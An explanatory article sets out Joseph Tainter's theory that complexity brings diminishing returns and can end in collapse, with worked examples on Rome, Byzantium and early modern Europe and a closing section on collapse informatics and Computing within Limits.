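# Joseph Tainter's Theory of Complexity and Its Energy Costs, Applied to Digital Societies

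## What Tainter means by complexity, cost and collapse

Joseph Tainter is an American anthropologist who studies why large, highly organised societies sometimes break down. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies deal with their problems by becoming more complex, that this complexity takes resources to maintain, and that each further investment of resources tends to bring a smaller benefit. In recent years, computing researchers and advocates of degrowth, a planned cut in production and consumption, have applied the theory to societies that depend on computers and networks.

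Tainter earned his doctorate at Northwestern University in 1975 with a study of prehistoric societies in west-central Illinois. After two years of teaching, he joined the United States Forest Service and worked there from 1977 to 2005. Early on, he wrote archaeological reports related to logging and mining in a national forest in New Mexico, and through his work he became interested in the ruins of Chaco Canyon. The society that built them became one of three detailed cases in his book, along with the Western Roman Empire and the Classic Maya. He moved to Arizona State University in 2005 and to Utah State University in 2007, and has since retired.

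Tainter told the podcast The Great Simplification that his theory of collapse began in 1983, when he was reading ecologists' work on how animals forage. They explained an animal's behaviour by the costs and benefits of its ways of finding food, and he realised that the same reasoning might explain why societies collapse.

Tainter thought most existing explanations of collapse, such as those blaming soil or barbarians, fitted only one society or a handful. In his view, nobody had one that worked across cases. He wanted a general explanation that would apply to bands of foragers as well as empires and be relevant to the present. His book therefore opens with eighteen short sketches, from the Western Chou kingdom in China to the Ik, a small people of Uganda. Utah State University's *USU Scholar Speaks on Societal Collapse at International Gatherings*, an account of his 2015 lecture tour, reports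 that people everywhere ask him whether our society is on the verge of collapse. His short answer is no, at least not imminently.

### Complexity

For Tainter, a society is more complex the larger it is, the more distinct parts and specialised roles it has, and the more means it has of holding them together. This is closer to something one could count than to the everyday sense of "complex" as hard to understand. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) shortens the definition to differentiation in structure and behaviour "and/or" the degree of organisation or constraint. The "and/or" leaves unclear whether a society with many loosely connected parts is more or less complex than one with few parts under tight control.

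Tainter illustrates complexity mostly by counting a society's parts. Hunter-gatherer societies have no more than a few dozen social roles. Modern European censuses recognise between 10,000 and 20,000 occupations, and an industrial society may have more than a million kinds of social position in all. He borrows a comparison of customs and objects from the anthropologist Julian Steward. Early anthropologists documented between 3,000 and 6,000 cultural elements, meaning separate items of custom and equipment, among the native peoples of western North America, whereas American forces landed at Casablanca in the Second World War with more than 500,000 types of artefact.

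These figures give little more than a sense of scale. The number of occupations in a census depends on how finely its officials distinguish them, and an inventory of an army's stores is a different kind of list from an ethnographer's notes on custom. Neither count measures organisation, the other half of the definition. Tainter does not combine them into an index that would score Rome and Britain.

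Complexity also differs from inequality, although the two often grow together. Tainter associates complexity chiefly with the variety of roles in a society. In early civilisations, a few people ranked far above the rest, but the variety of roles was still small. Later, as several hierarchies developed alongside each other, inequality fell and variety increased.

Tainter treats complexity as a matter of degree, with no threshold at which a society becomes complex, and he does not use the word as praise. He mostly avoids the word "civilisation" because, in popular use, it ranks societies by how much they resemble our own. Large states are unusual and appeared only within the last 6,000 years. By one estimate he cites, small self-governing communities account for 99.8 per cent of human history.

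### Collapse

Tainter writes that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A level is *established* if the society had been at it, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore classes the break-up of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire building, not a collapse. A loss is *significant* if it removes a substantial part of the political structure, and *rapid* if it happens within a few decades. A slower or milder loss is only weakness or decline.

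Not all of his own cases fit that timetable. In Mycenaean Greece the palaces fell one after another from about 1200 BC, but the civilisation did not disappear completely until about 1050, a century and a half later. "A few decades" therefore seems best read as a rule of thumb, and a strict reader could argue that some of his examples do not qualify.

The signs of collapse follow from the definition of complexity. Specialisation, central control, trade and the exchange of information all decline, and the territory under a single government shrinks. By about 1750 BC, for example, builders in the cities of the Indus valley were reusing old bricks and had stopped keeping street fronts to a standard, and potters had set up kilns inside the city walls.

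Tainter leaves depopulation out of his definition of collapse, though he says it typically accompanies collapse as a cause or consequence. In Mycenaean Greece, for example, the population fell by an estimated 75 to 90 per cent. By his definition, if the villages under a chief go back to running their own affairs, and fighting over them, that is a collapse even if everyone is still alive. The Byzantine state, by contrast, survived the plague that reached the Mediterranean in 541, which killed between a quarter and a third of the population.

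A society can also collapse while its ruling dynasty survives. The Western Chou kingdom collapsed in 771 BC, when northern invaders killed the king and sacked his capital, but the dynasty's kings remained as figureheads for another five centuries while regional lords fought for supremacy. Confucius lived in that period, and much of classical Chinese philosophy dates from it, so a political collapse need not be a cultural one. When Spain, France and Britain lost their empires, their governments at home carried on, so Tainter sets them apart from most of his ancient cases.

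### Cost, and why it comes down to energy

Tainter defines the cost of complexity as the energy, labour, money or time that people need to create, maintain and replace a system as it acquires more specialists, regulation and information. Under a new licensing rule, for example, the government pays inspectors, applicants spend time filling in forms, and heating the office uses energy.

Tainter can count labour, time and money together with energy as costs of complexity because he starts from the premise that a human society, like any living system, needs a continuous flow of energy. Labour takes muscle and attention, and both depend on food. Time counts because people have to eat while they spend it. Money is a claim on other people's labour and goods. The connection is easy to see in a farming society, where nearly everything comes from the harvest and a tax paid in coins is in effect paid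 in grain. Tainter points out that before fossil fuels, people in more complex societies worked harder.

*Resource Transitions and Energy Gain* (Tainter, Allen and colleagues, 2003) treats even a conqueror's plunder, such as precious metals and works of art, as surplus that the defeated people had stored up over many years. Once the conqueror has spent it, the province yields only what its fields produce from each year's sunlight.

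Societies vary enormously in how much energy they have. Tainter cites an estimate by the anthropologist Leslie White that a society running mainly on human muscle has about a twentieth of a horsepower per person. Members of industrial societies have hundreds or thousands of horsepower each.

In principle, then, every kind of cost can be measured in energy, but in practice the conversions are rough. A judge eats about as much as a ploughman, yet a society pays far more for an hour of the judge's time. Counting the judge's years of training closes some of that gap, but nobody has the data to do this for a whole society. Tainter concedes that no collapsed ancient society left the detailed records that a quantitative test would need.

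### Average and marginal return

Whether a cost is worthwhile depends on the benefit it brings, which can be measured in two ways. The *average return* is the total benefit divided by the total cost. The *marginal return* is the extra benefit from one more unit of cost. The two can differ widely, and Tainter's theory is about marginal return.

American dairy farming between 1850 and 1910 is a useful example because the economic historian Fred Bateman calculated both the hours worked and the milk produced, and Tainter reprints his figures. Over those sixty years, farmers began milking through the winter, fed their cows better and kept stricter hygiene standards. The entries in the last column below are differences, except the bottom one, which is the extra milk divided by the extra hours.

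| Per cow, per year | 1850 | 1910 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (pounds) | 2,371 | 3,570 | 1,199 |
| Labour (hours) | 77.0 | 140.6 | 63.6 |
| Milk per hour (pounds) | 30.8 | 25.4 | 18.9 |

The average return fell from 30.8 pounds of milk an hour to 25.4, a drop of about a sixth. The marginal return, the milk gained from each added hour of work, was only 18.9 pounds, nearly 40 per cent less than the average in 1850. The average fell less because it combines the added hours with the more productive original ones.

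The extra work still added milk, but less per hour, so the farmers were getting *diminishing returns*. If they had kept adding work until it reduced their total milk, they would have reached *negative returns*. The two are easy to confuse, and a society can live with diminishing returns for a very long time.

Some of the added hours in the example went into hygiene, which makes milk cleaner but not heavier, so counting only pounds leaves out part of their benefit. This weakness matters for the whole theory because Tainter applies the same arithmetic to entire societies, with complexity as the input and whatever people get from it, such as food, order or defence, as the output. Choosing what to count is much harder for a society than for milk.

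### Subsidies, energy return and throughput

A society can sustain complexity that brings poor returns if it finds energy beyond its own labour and yearly harvest. Tainter calls this an *energy subsidy*. Ancient states usually got theirs by conquest. The Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia in 167 BC and were able to stop taxing themselves. Industrial societies get theirs mainly from coal, oil and gas, which, like captured treasure, took far longer to accumulate than they take to use up.

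Extracting energy from a store also takes energy. The *energy return on investment* is the energy obtained divided by the energy spent to obtain it. If an oil field yields twenty units of energy for every unit the drillers put in, its return is 20, and nineteen units are left for other uses. At a return of 2, half of the output goes back into producing more. Tainter and colleagues call this ratio "energy gain", although they also use that phrase for the difference between energy obtained and energy spent.

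The ratio depends on the deposit and the technology. Miners take the easiest seams first, so the return tends to fall as a deposit runs down. But Watt's steam engine greatly raised the return on deep coal. What counts as a good energy source also changes. Alexander the Great's soldiers found burning pools of petroleum in central Asia and had no use for them, except perhaps to keep warm.

*Throughput*, a term from ecological economics, is the total flow of energy and materials through a society, from extraction to waste. It can grow even while each use becomes more efficient. Tainter and colleagues give the example that American cars were far more efficient by 2003 than the heavy models of the 1950s and 1960s, but the larger fleet burned more petroleum. Tainter (2011) argues in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* that growing complexity compels people to use more resources, so conservation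 alone will not be enough.

Tainter's readers now disagree about whether computers on the whole add to the cost of complexity or reduce it. Tainter observed in 2006 that the software industry shifts the cost of supporting its complicated products onto users and technical staff. He also observed that information technology had saved the American armed forces a good deal of money, because accurate weapons waste less ammunition.

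## Tainter's argument that complexity solves problems at a rising cost

In Tainter's theory, the cost of complexity is what eventually makes a society fragile. In 1988 he condensed the theory into four propositions:

1. Human societies are organisations that solve problems.
2. Social and political systems need energy to keep going.
3. As a society becomes more complex, its cost per person rises.
4. Investing in complexity as a way of solving problems often reaches a point where marginal returns decline.

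Tainter explains collapse with the last of these four propositions, that investment in complexity often reaches a point of declining marginal returns. The other three lead up to it. The word "often" is an important qualification. Tainter collects examples of declining returns from farming, mining and government, but he warns that they do not show that every economic trend follows the same course, or that a decline in any one field is permanent.

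A "problem" can be almost anything that threatens how people live or how rulers rule, such as a run of bad harvests, a hostile neighbour or a hungry crowd in the capital. Scholars have long disagreed about whether states arose to meet shared needs or to protect the property of a few. Tainter thinks his argument works either way, because in both cases the state is solving somebody's problem. But this leaves open whose benefits count. New tax collectors may bring an emperor an excellent return and the peasants a terrible one, and there is no neutral way to combine the two.

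The cost per person rises partly because specialists eat food that other people grow, and partly because larger groups need more co-ordination. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred people can form 4,950, so each member of the larger group has eleven times as many others to deal with. Tainter cites work by the anthropologist Gregory Johnson showing that the communication load grows faster than the group. Eventually people cannot keep up, and a hierarchy tends to appear. The hierarchy saves everyone from talking to everyone else, but it adds officials whom others must feed.

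### Why cheap solutions come first

Tainter believes that people are generally averse to complexity because it means more work. He cites the anthropologist Richard Lee, who found that !Kung foragers in the Kalahari got all the food they needed by working two and a half days a week. The economist A. V. Chayanov studied 25 families in the Russian farming community of Volokolamsk and found that the larger the share of workers in a household, the less each of them worked. Both groups could have produced more but preferred leisure.

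When a problem does force such people to act, they first choose the remedy that takes the fewest resources. Farmers with plenty of land clear a patch of forest, plant it for a few years and move on. They shorten the fallow, weed, manure and irrigate only when land runs short. The English burned wood until a growing population had cleared much of the forest. They then turned, with some reluctance, to coal, which was dirtier and harder to get, and had to dig ever deeper for it until water flooded the mines. Tainter sees government developing in the same way, with part-time leaders before full-time ones and general administrators before specialised ones. Once people have used the easier solutions, the next problem takes more resources to solve. Tainter makes a similar argument about schooling, medicine and invention.

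The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that when farmers work a piece of land harder, the land yields more but each hour of labour yields less. Tainter supports her argument with figures from northern Greece. He reports that labour applied there at about 200 hours per hectare each year was about 15 times as productive as labour applied at 2,000 hours, though the farmer who works 2,000 hours will certainly harvest more per hectare.

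Both statements can be true only if the ratio compares marginal returns. Suppose it compared average returns, and an hour's work on the heavily worked hectare yielded one basket of grain. An hour on the lightly worked hectare would then yield fifteen. The first hectare would produce 2,000 baskets from 2,000 hours of work and the second 3,000 baskets from 200 hours, so ten times the work would produce a smaller crop.

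The figure makes sense as a marginal ratio. An extra hour adds about fifteen times as much grain for a farmer who has worked 200 hours as for one who has worked 2,000. The average grain per hour must have fallen by less than a factor of ten, since ten times the labour produced a larger harvest. Tainter labelled his graph of the Greek data "marginal productivity" in the 1988 book, but the 2006 sentence omits the word "marginal", and a reader who takes the ratio for an average will think intensive farming much more wasteful than it is.

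The rule that people use the cheapest solutions first has exceptions. They do not always know which solution is cheapest, and Tainter accepts that they do some costly things, such as importing rare prestige goods, for reasons that are not directly economic. A larger difficulty is that people can invent new solutions. Mine owners used steam engines to pump out flooded pits. This made coal cheaper, and cheaper coal made it worth building more engines. Tainter replies that invention has diminishing returns too. Engineers found it much harder to save fuel on a twentieth-century steam engine than on an eighteenth-century one, and each improvement saved less.

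### The curve

Tainter illustrates his argument with a curve that plots the benefits of complexity against its level. The curve rises more and more steeply to a point he marks C1, then less and less steeply until it peaks at C2. It then falls, and at C3 the benefits are back to what they were at C1. Tainter captions the curve as the marginal product of complexity, but it plots the total benefit, and the marginal return is its slope.

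Tainter gives no equation, but a simple one can illustrate the part of the curve after C1, the part his argument concerns. Let C be the level of complexity, and let the total benefit be 20C − C². The first unit of complexity then adds 19 units of benefit, the eighth adds 5, the tenth adds 1, and the eleventh subtracts 1. Returns diminish but stay positive through the tenth unit, and are negative from the eleventh on.

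Suppose also that each unit of complexity costs 4, measured in the same units as the benefit.

| Complexity | Total benefit | Total cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 8 | 96 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 12 | 96 | 48 | 48 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

At a complexity of 12 the society gets a benefit of 96, the same as at 8, so falling from 12 to 8 would save it 16 in cost with no loss of benefit. Even at 4 it would be no worse off, after cost, than at 12. This is the sense in which Tainter, in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, calls collapse an "economizing process" that may well benefit much of the population. He thinks the clear losers are people who have no means of growing their own food.

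In the arithmetic, a society can go back down the line it climbed, but this is probably harder in practice. A population that has grown to depend on irrigation or grain ships may be too large to live the way its ancestors did at 8. Tainter discusses this difficulty in the case of the Maya, whose lowland cities lost most of their people. He answers that archaeologists cannot be sure the loss happened at the same time as the political collapse, and that some of the missing people may have moved away. He adds that a step that saves costs in the short run can still turn out badly.

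Tainter's 2006 caption for the curve describes C3 as a point where the costs of complexity exceed the benefits. The curve cannot show this because it has no line for cost. In the example, a society at 12 still has benefits that exceed its costs by 48, and the two do not become equal until 16. At 12, however, the last few steps have added cost and made matters worse.

### From declining returns to collapse

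Tainter argues that declining returns make a society vulnerable in two ways. One is that they use up its reserves. Large states expect local crop failures and border raids, but occasionally they face something much bigger, such as a long drought or a major invasion. To get through it, they need stored grain, money in the treasury, or spare land and labour. As returns decline, the government spends more and more of these reserves on its ordinary running costs. It then has to meet the emergency out of the year's budget, and even if it succeeds, it is weaker when the next one arrives.

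Tainter's example is Rome, which survived a series of military disasters in its war against Hannibal in the late third century BC. The defeat at Hadrianople in AD 378 was a smaller loss relative to the state's size and wealth, but it did grave damage. Tainter also says the invaders who broke into the empire in the first decade of the fifth century were fewer than those Roman armies had defeated in the late third century AD.

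Tainter concludes that once a society's returns on complexity are declining, collapse becomes mathematically likely given enough time. Taken literally, that holds for any society with a constant risk of disaster, whether or not its returns are declining. A state with a 1 per cent chance each year of a crisis it cannot survive has a 63 per cent chance of meeting one within a century. Thin reserves raise the yearly risk because smaller crises become fatal. At 3 per cent a year, the chance over a century is 95 per cent.

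The other way is through disaffection. When taxes go up while roads, canals and frontier defences get worse, both villagers and nobles begin to see an advantage in looking after themselves. Peasants rarely win a revolt without allies, and Tainter thinks they more often stop caring whether the state survives. Some join its enemies, as miners in the Balkans did in 378 when they went over to the Visigoths as a group. The government then has to spend more on policing or placating its subjects while its income shrinks, so it raises taxes again.

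Tainter does not think heavy taxation is enough to explain revolts, since Maya farmers put up with severe demands for centuries. He suggests that a marked fall in what people get for their taxes matters more. This is plausible, but it would be hard to check for the Maya, who left no record of what their farmers thought they were getting.

Tainter also argues that collapse can happen only in a power vacuum, where no neighbour is strong enough to take over. If a neighbour is strong enough, it annexes the failing state, and the society gets a new government but keeps most of its complexity. In that case, declining returns lead to slow decline or a change of regime.

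### Why a society does not simply stop

The society in the table has diminishing returns from its first unit of complexity, but this need not cause harm. Its eighth unit brings 5 and costs 4, while a ninth would bring 3 and cost 4. If people stop at eight, they can keep a surplus of 64 indefinitely. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not produce collapse. Explaining collapse requires another premise about why people keep adding complexity past that point, or why the surplus disappears.

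A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made much the same complaint in the blog's *Your Book Review*, asking why a state cannot develop until it gets the highest possible yield and then stop growing. The reviewer was indignant that Tainter had scattered his answers around the book. The answers can be combined, and they explain different things.

Tainter argues that societies grow more complex mainly because problems keep arising. Foragers who run short of food can often spread out over more land, but people in a crowded farming country cannot, so they have to organise to solve the problem. Tainter stresses that the new complexity often only restores what people had before. If food production drops below about 2,000 calories per person per day, a new administration may bring it back up to 2,000, but people must then support the administration as well.

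This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that a new enemy would plunder 15 units a year and that maintaining a larger army to keep him out takes 10. Raising the army is sensible, but it leaves the society 10 units a year worse off than before the enemy appeared. After six such problems, each handled as well as the government could, the surplus has fallen from 64 to 4, and the next bad harvest could cause collapse.

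But the surplus stays that low only if the old costs remain, and a government might disband the army when the enemy goes away. So Tainter's argument also depends on a *ratchet effect*, which makes increases in complexity hard to reverse. He observes that standing armies rarely shrink and that taxes go up more often than they come down. When a government gives free bread to a city, the citizens soon regard it as the minimum they are owed. When lobbyists find a loophole in a tax law, officials close it, the lobbyists find another, and each side hires more specialists.

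Tainter borrows figures from C. Northcote Parkinson, a satirist of bureaucracy. Between 1914 and 1967 the number of capital ships in the British navy fell from 542 to 114, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 4,366 to 33,574. (Tainter gives this as an increase of 769 per cent, but the increase is 669 per cent, to 769 per cent of the original number.) The figures show that shrinking the fleet did not reduce the number of officials. They do not show that all the new officials were wasted, because a modern ship presumably needs more paperwork than a battleship of 1914.

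Astral Codex Ten's reviewer thinks that the difficulty of reversing complexity is the real cause of collapse, if Tainter's model is right at all. Farmers can stop working their worst fields, and a government can close a laboratory and keep its discoveries, but a human organisation is much harder to undo. That seems a fair reading of the book, and it shifts the theory's emphasis from declining returns to irreversibility. Declining returns make further complexity less worthwhile, but it becomes a permanent burden because societies can't easily remove it.

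Finally, people may not see the full cost of complexity. Tainter argues that complexity grows in small steps, each an affordable and reasonable response to a current problem, and that the damage comes from the total. Governments also defer the costs by borrowing or debasing the currency, or shift them to others. In a hierarchy, the benefits often go to those at the top while those at the bottom bear the costs, so the people who decide on the next step may never learn what the last one cost.

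Hidden costs explain only some overshooting. In the example, officials who notice only half the cost will increase complexity to nine units, and those who notice none of it will go to ten. Neither group has a reason to go to 12 unless it is also wrong about the benefits or collects benefits that the rest of the population does not share. Collapse through negative returns therefore requires much more than collapse through a dwindling surplus, and Tainter does not always distinguish the two.

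### The energy–complexity spiral

Tainter thinks that a problem usually comes first, that people make their society more complex to solve it, and that they find the energy this requires only afterwards, by taxing peasants harder or developing a new source. An older view holds that surplus energy comes first. Once farmers grow more than they need, some people are free to become priests, potters or kings, and so a complex society develops. Ecosystems work somewhat like this, since more available energy and water tend to support more species. Tainter objects that the older view assumes people want complexity and will take it up whenever they have enough energy. The leisure of the !Kung and the Russian peasants counts against that assumption.

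The new energy then creates more problems. Tainter (2016), in *Nexus of Population, Energy, Innovation, and Complexity*, explains that societies grow rapidly on the rare occasions when energy is abundant. Dense populations create social, economic and resource problems, and people respond by becoming more complex. A more complex society needs more energy per person, so people look for more energy and the cycle repeats. This cycle is the *energy–complexity spiral*.

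A new energy subsidy can also make the curve rise again. Tainter draws this second rise at the point where a society facing declining returns conquers a rich neighbour, taps a new fuel or adopts an important invention. The second rise eventually flattens as the first did, and the costs of occupying a conquered province continue for centuries.

How a society can reduce its energy use depends on whether its complexity comes from surplus energy or from the need to solve problems. If surplus energy leads to complexity, then complexity is something of a luxury, and people who want to use less energy can give some of it up. If problems lead to complexity, a society that cuts its energy use has to leave some problems unsolved or find simpler ways of solving them. Tainter holds the second view, so he expects a sustainable future to require continued high energy consumption.

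Tainter accepts that an influx of energy sometimes comes first and sets off a burst of complexity, but he calls such cases rare. They include the last two hundred years, however, when population and complexity grew rapidly on fossil fuel. The older view that surplus energy drives complexity might therefore describe industrial societies better than it describes Rome. Tainter would reply that even the great energy transitions usually began with a search for solutions, as when the English turned to coal because they were running out of wood. Both can be true, since a shortage may explain why people first dug for coal even if the abundance that followed may explain much of what they did with it.

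Tainter (1996), in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, wrote that problem-solving systems eventually either require increasing energy subsidies or collapse. As remedies, Tainter (1995), in *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, had proposed knowing where one's society stands in the long development of complexity and developing more energy for solving problems. By 2006 he was also describing a third outcome, deliberate simplification, and had a historical case for each of the three.

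### Rome

The Roman Republic's conquests paid for themselves. Tainter reports that the state budget rose from 100 million to 200 million sesterces after Rome annexed Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, in 130 BC. Pompey's conquest of Syria in 63 BC raised it to 340 million. Julius Caesar took so much gold from Gaul that the metal lost 36 per cent of its value.

Then the Romans began to run out of neighbours worth conquering. Persia was too strong, and the German forests were too poor. Distance was also an obstacle, since carting wheat 480 kilometres by road doubled its price. Augustus, the first emperor, ended the policy of expansion, and from then on the government had to rely mainly on taxes from the harvest. These covered the expenses of an ordinary year but left little for a war.

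In AD 64 Nero, who was paying for a war in the east and for rebuilding Rome after the Great Fire, reduced the silver in the denarius, the coin that paid the troops. Tainter wrote in 2006 that the silver content fell from 98 to 93 per cent, while his book gives about 90 per cent for the new coin. Later emperors cut it much further. It averaged 58 per cent under Septimius Severus, who reigned from 193 to 211, and by the 260s the coin that had largely replaced the denarius contained less than 5 per cent silver. A legionary's yearly pay rose from 225 denarii under Augustus to 750 by 235, though part of the increase only made up for the coin's lower silver content.

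Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire nearly fell apart. Tainter describes almost continuous war in those years, with 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. Diocletian and Constantine restored order by building a larger and more elaborate government. They split the provinces into smaller ones, separated civil from military administration, and set up several imperial courts, each with its own staff. They also required people to stay in their fathers' occupations and made villages jointly responsible for their members' taxes.

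Tainter states that Diocletian and Constantine doubled the army, but according to the figures in his book, a good part of the growth happened during the crisis before they took power. The army had just over 300,000 men before 235 and 400,000 when Diocletian took power in 284. The two emperors raised it to between 500,000 and 600,000, so the doubling took about seventy years.

The money to pay for all this had become nearly worthless. A modius of wheat, about nine litres, sold for half a denarius in the second century. In 301 Diocletian tried to hold the price at 100 denarii, but by 338 it was over 10,000 in Egypt. So the government took much of its revenue in goods, and it demanded the land tax whether or not anyone had farmed the land. Peasants who owned their land owed about a third of the crop. Those who could not pay borrowed, fled, or put themselves under the protection of a great landowner.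 In some provinces under the emperor Valens (364–378), a third to a half of the arable land lay abandoned. When Germanic troops in Italy went unpaid in 476, they deposed the last western emperor.

The abandoned fields are Tainter's best evidence of negative returns, because the taxes that funded defence were reducing the harvests from which they were paid. The rest of the evidence is mostly about cost. It shows that the empire was spending more and more to keep what it had, but not what a cheaper government would have achieved. Tainter himself says that Diocletian's changes ensured the empire's survival for a while longer, and the West lasted nearly two more centuries, which is a considerable benefit to set against the cost. Historians also dispute how bad the later empire really was.

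### Byzantium

The eastern half of the empire outlived the western half but nearly collapsed in the seventh century. According to Tainter, the Byzantines fought Persia for 26 years merely to restore the borders of a generation earlier. Almost at once, Arab armies permanently took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, the richest provinces. The emperor Heraclius had already halved military pay in 616. Around 659 the government halved it again, to a quarter of its old level, and still could not find the money.

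The Byzantine state then stopped trying to pay its army in the old way and instead gave soldiers land, on condition that they and their descendants would serve. Since the soldiers now fed themselves, the state needed fewer officials to collect taxes and hand out wages, and it merged the civil administration of the provinces into the military. Tainter thinks the soldiers also fought better because they were defending their own farms. During the eighth century the empire recovered Greece and the southern Balkans, and after 840 it nearly doubled in size. By the early eleventh century Basil II had pushed the frontier back to the Danube.

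In the worked example's terms, the Byzantines deliberately moved from 12 down towards 8. In the process, cities across Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic, and literature dwindled to little more than lives of saints. The Byzantines had little choice. Tainter observes that people turn to this kind of remedy only when they can no longer carry on as before.

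The Byzantine case is awkward for Tainter's 1988 argument that a state among strong rivals has to keep up its complexity whatever the cost, because any rival would exploit a retreat to something simpler. The Byzantines had very dangerous neighbours, and simplifying helped them survive. One could reply that they kept an emperor, a capital and an army, and simplified only what lay behind the front line. If so, rivals force a state to keep up its fighting strength, and complexity matters only as far as that strength depends on it. This claim is weaker than Tainter's, and it makes the ratchet towards complexity look less rigid.

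### Early modern Europe

European states faced the same pressure from rivals but went in the other direction. In the fifteenth century, siege guns ended the advantage of stone castles. Engineers responded with low, thick walls, angled bastions and extensive outworks, which withstood bombardment but were ruinously expensive. Tainter gives the example of Siena, which spent so much on such walls against Florence that it could not afford an army, and Florence conquered it.

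Between 1500 and 1700 several states enlarged their armies tenfold. The cost of putting a soldier in the field rose by 500 per cent in the decades before 1630. James IV of Scotland spent nearly half a year's income on one ship, the *Great Michael*, and a tenth of his annual budget on seamen's wages. Kings borrowed to keep up, at interest rates that rose from 18 per cent in the 1520s to 49 per cent in the 1550s. Spain's debts grew by 3,000 per cent in the century after 1556, despite the treasure from its American colonies.

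Despite all this, no state gained a lasting advantage. Any state with money could buy the new weapons or hire mercenaries, and when one power seemed about to dominate, the others allied against it. Tainter regards arms races as the classic example of diminishing returns to complexity, and he has a strong case if the return is measured in security. But the competition also encouraged science, new technology and political change, which he mentions but does not count as benefits. Counting them would make the return look better, though it is doubtful that any king spent the money for those purposes.

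Tainter's reasoning about Rome implies that several of these states should have collapsed. He argues that they did not because a rival would have taken over any state that failed, leaving no power vacuum in which it could collapse. European peasants also had little to gain from letting their state fall, since its replacement would have been much like it. Tainter suggests that this is partly why they and other discontented groups pressed for a share in government instead.

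The other reason is that Europeans found new resources, first by taking the produce of foreign lands and later by using coal, oil and nuclear power. Tainter credits their ingenuity but also their luck, since these resources happened to be available. The people whose surplus the Europeans took bore part of the cost of a contest that brought them no security. Hidden costs of this kind make complexity look affordable to those who decide on it.

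Tainter says present-day industrial countries still follow this European pattern. If he is right that rivalry keeps any one state from collapsing alone, these countries could collapse only if they all reached exhaustion together. He believes this happened to the Maya cities, which fell within a few decades of one another.

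## The case for applying the theory to digital societies

Tainter's remark about who bears the cost of complicated software comes from a 2006 list of ways institutions cope with complexity. One way is to shift the cost onto other people or into the future. His other examples of this include budget deficits and the debased Roman coinage.

A company that adds a feature to its program pays its programmers for the work once. Thousands of customers then spend time learning the feature, updating it and troubleshooting the problems it causes. Few of those hours appear in the company's accounts, so they give the company little reason to stop adding features.

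Tainter wrote only one sentence about the software industry, but others have applied his theory to computing in much more depth. In *The collapse of complex software*, the software engineer Nolan Lawson (2022) applies it to software itself. He calls complexity the "primary enemy" of the societies Tainter studied, which is harsher than Tainter's view that complexity is not harmful in itself and that people resort to it because it usually works.

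### Collapse informatics

The first researchers to build a programme on the theory worked in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In *Collapse Informatics*, Tomlinson, Silberman and colleagues (2012) asked what their field should do if industrial civilisation does not last. They took their definition of collapse from Tainter, along with his 1988 warning that without a new energy subsidy, living standards would fall and a global collapse would eventually follow. They defined collapse informatics as designing systems "in the abundant present for use in a future of scarcity".

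To show how large the present subsidy is, they cite an estimate that a barrel of oil does as much work as 25,000 hours of manual labour. That is about right if all the heat in the barrel, some 1,700 kilowatt-hours, is compared with the output of a labourer working steadily at 70 watts. But an engine turns only about a third of that heat into motion, so a fairer figure is 8,000 hours, which is still about four years of full-time work.

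Tomlinson and colleagues argue for preparing early for collapse, though they do not think it is certain or necessarily close, because ways of life take a long time to change. A city might need decades to learn to grow its own food. They use two terms from environmental research to explain what preparation involves. *Vulnerability* is how badly a change in circumstances would hurt people, given how close to harm they already are. *Adaptive capacity* is how much people could reduce that vulnerability by rearranging things.

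Suppose that a doubling of the oil price would leave a city short of a fifth of its food, and that nearby farms could eventually cut the shortfall to a tenth. The difference is the city's adaptive capacity. Finding out which crops grow well locally increases that capacity and costs little. Switching to local food is expensive and exposes the city to local droughts, so whether it is worth doing depends on how likely the oil price is to double.

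Tomlinson and colleagues also think computing could help cause a collapse. They cite Moshe Vardi, then editor of a leading computing magazine, who argued that information technology played a major role in the financial crisis of the late 2000s. He thought the financial system had become so complex that even its experts could not understand it. He also warned that society would collapse if an electromagnetic pulse destroyed its computers. The first danger is that computers allow institutions to grow more complicated than anyone can follow, and the second is that those institutions then cannot work without computers.

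Tomlinson, Blevis and colleagues (2013), in *Collapse Informatics and Practice*, considered how designers might change everyday habits before scarcity arrives. They observed that the web and instant messaging spread through markets and open-source development, without new laws or a new ideology, and hoped that habits suited to scarcity could spread the same way. But people took up the web because it offered them more, and it is hard to see why a market would spread tools for living with less before people need them.

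The timing has also been hard to predict. In 2012 the group reported estimates that world oil production had already peaked or would peak within decades. A year later they accepted that new supplies might delay an energy crisis long enough for another source to take over. Production has since risen further.

An online review of the field's vocabulary, also titled *Collapse Informatics*, describes software for such a future as decentralised, modular and simple enough to run on existing hardware. The wiki page *Collapse computing* gives a working example, Collapse OS, which is an operating system and set of tools for restarting computer technology after a collapse.

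### Computing within Limits and refactoring society

In 2015 several of these researchers started the Computing within Limits workshops, with funders including two universities, Facebook and Google. *The LIMITS of Time* (Biira and Doğan, 2026) reviews a decade of the workshop papers and describes the community's purpose as turning computing away from growth and towards long-term well-being.

Nardi, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Within Limits*, explain that the group drew heavily on collapse informatics but shifted the emphasis from societal decline to planetary limits. They ask computing researchers to question growth, study conditions of scarcity and cut energy and material use. They read Tainter as arguing that civilisations eventually collapse, over decades or centuries. Tainter claims less than that. A decline over centuries is not a collapse by his definition, and he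 thinks new energy subsidies can keep a society going. Nardi and colleagues think modern science and knowledge of history give us a good chance of moving to an economy with a steady throughput, which earlier societies lacked the means to plan.

They also describe a cycle of growth in computing. Companies design new services, which increase demand, so they build more capacity, and the spare capacity makes further services possible. Other researchers named this the "cornucopian paradigm". It resembles Tainter's energy–complexity spiral but starts with spare capacity instead of a problem, which puts it much closer to the older view that surplus comes before complexity. Tainter rejects that view for most of history.

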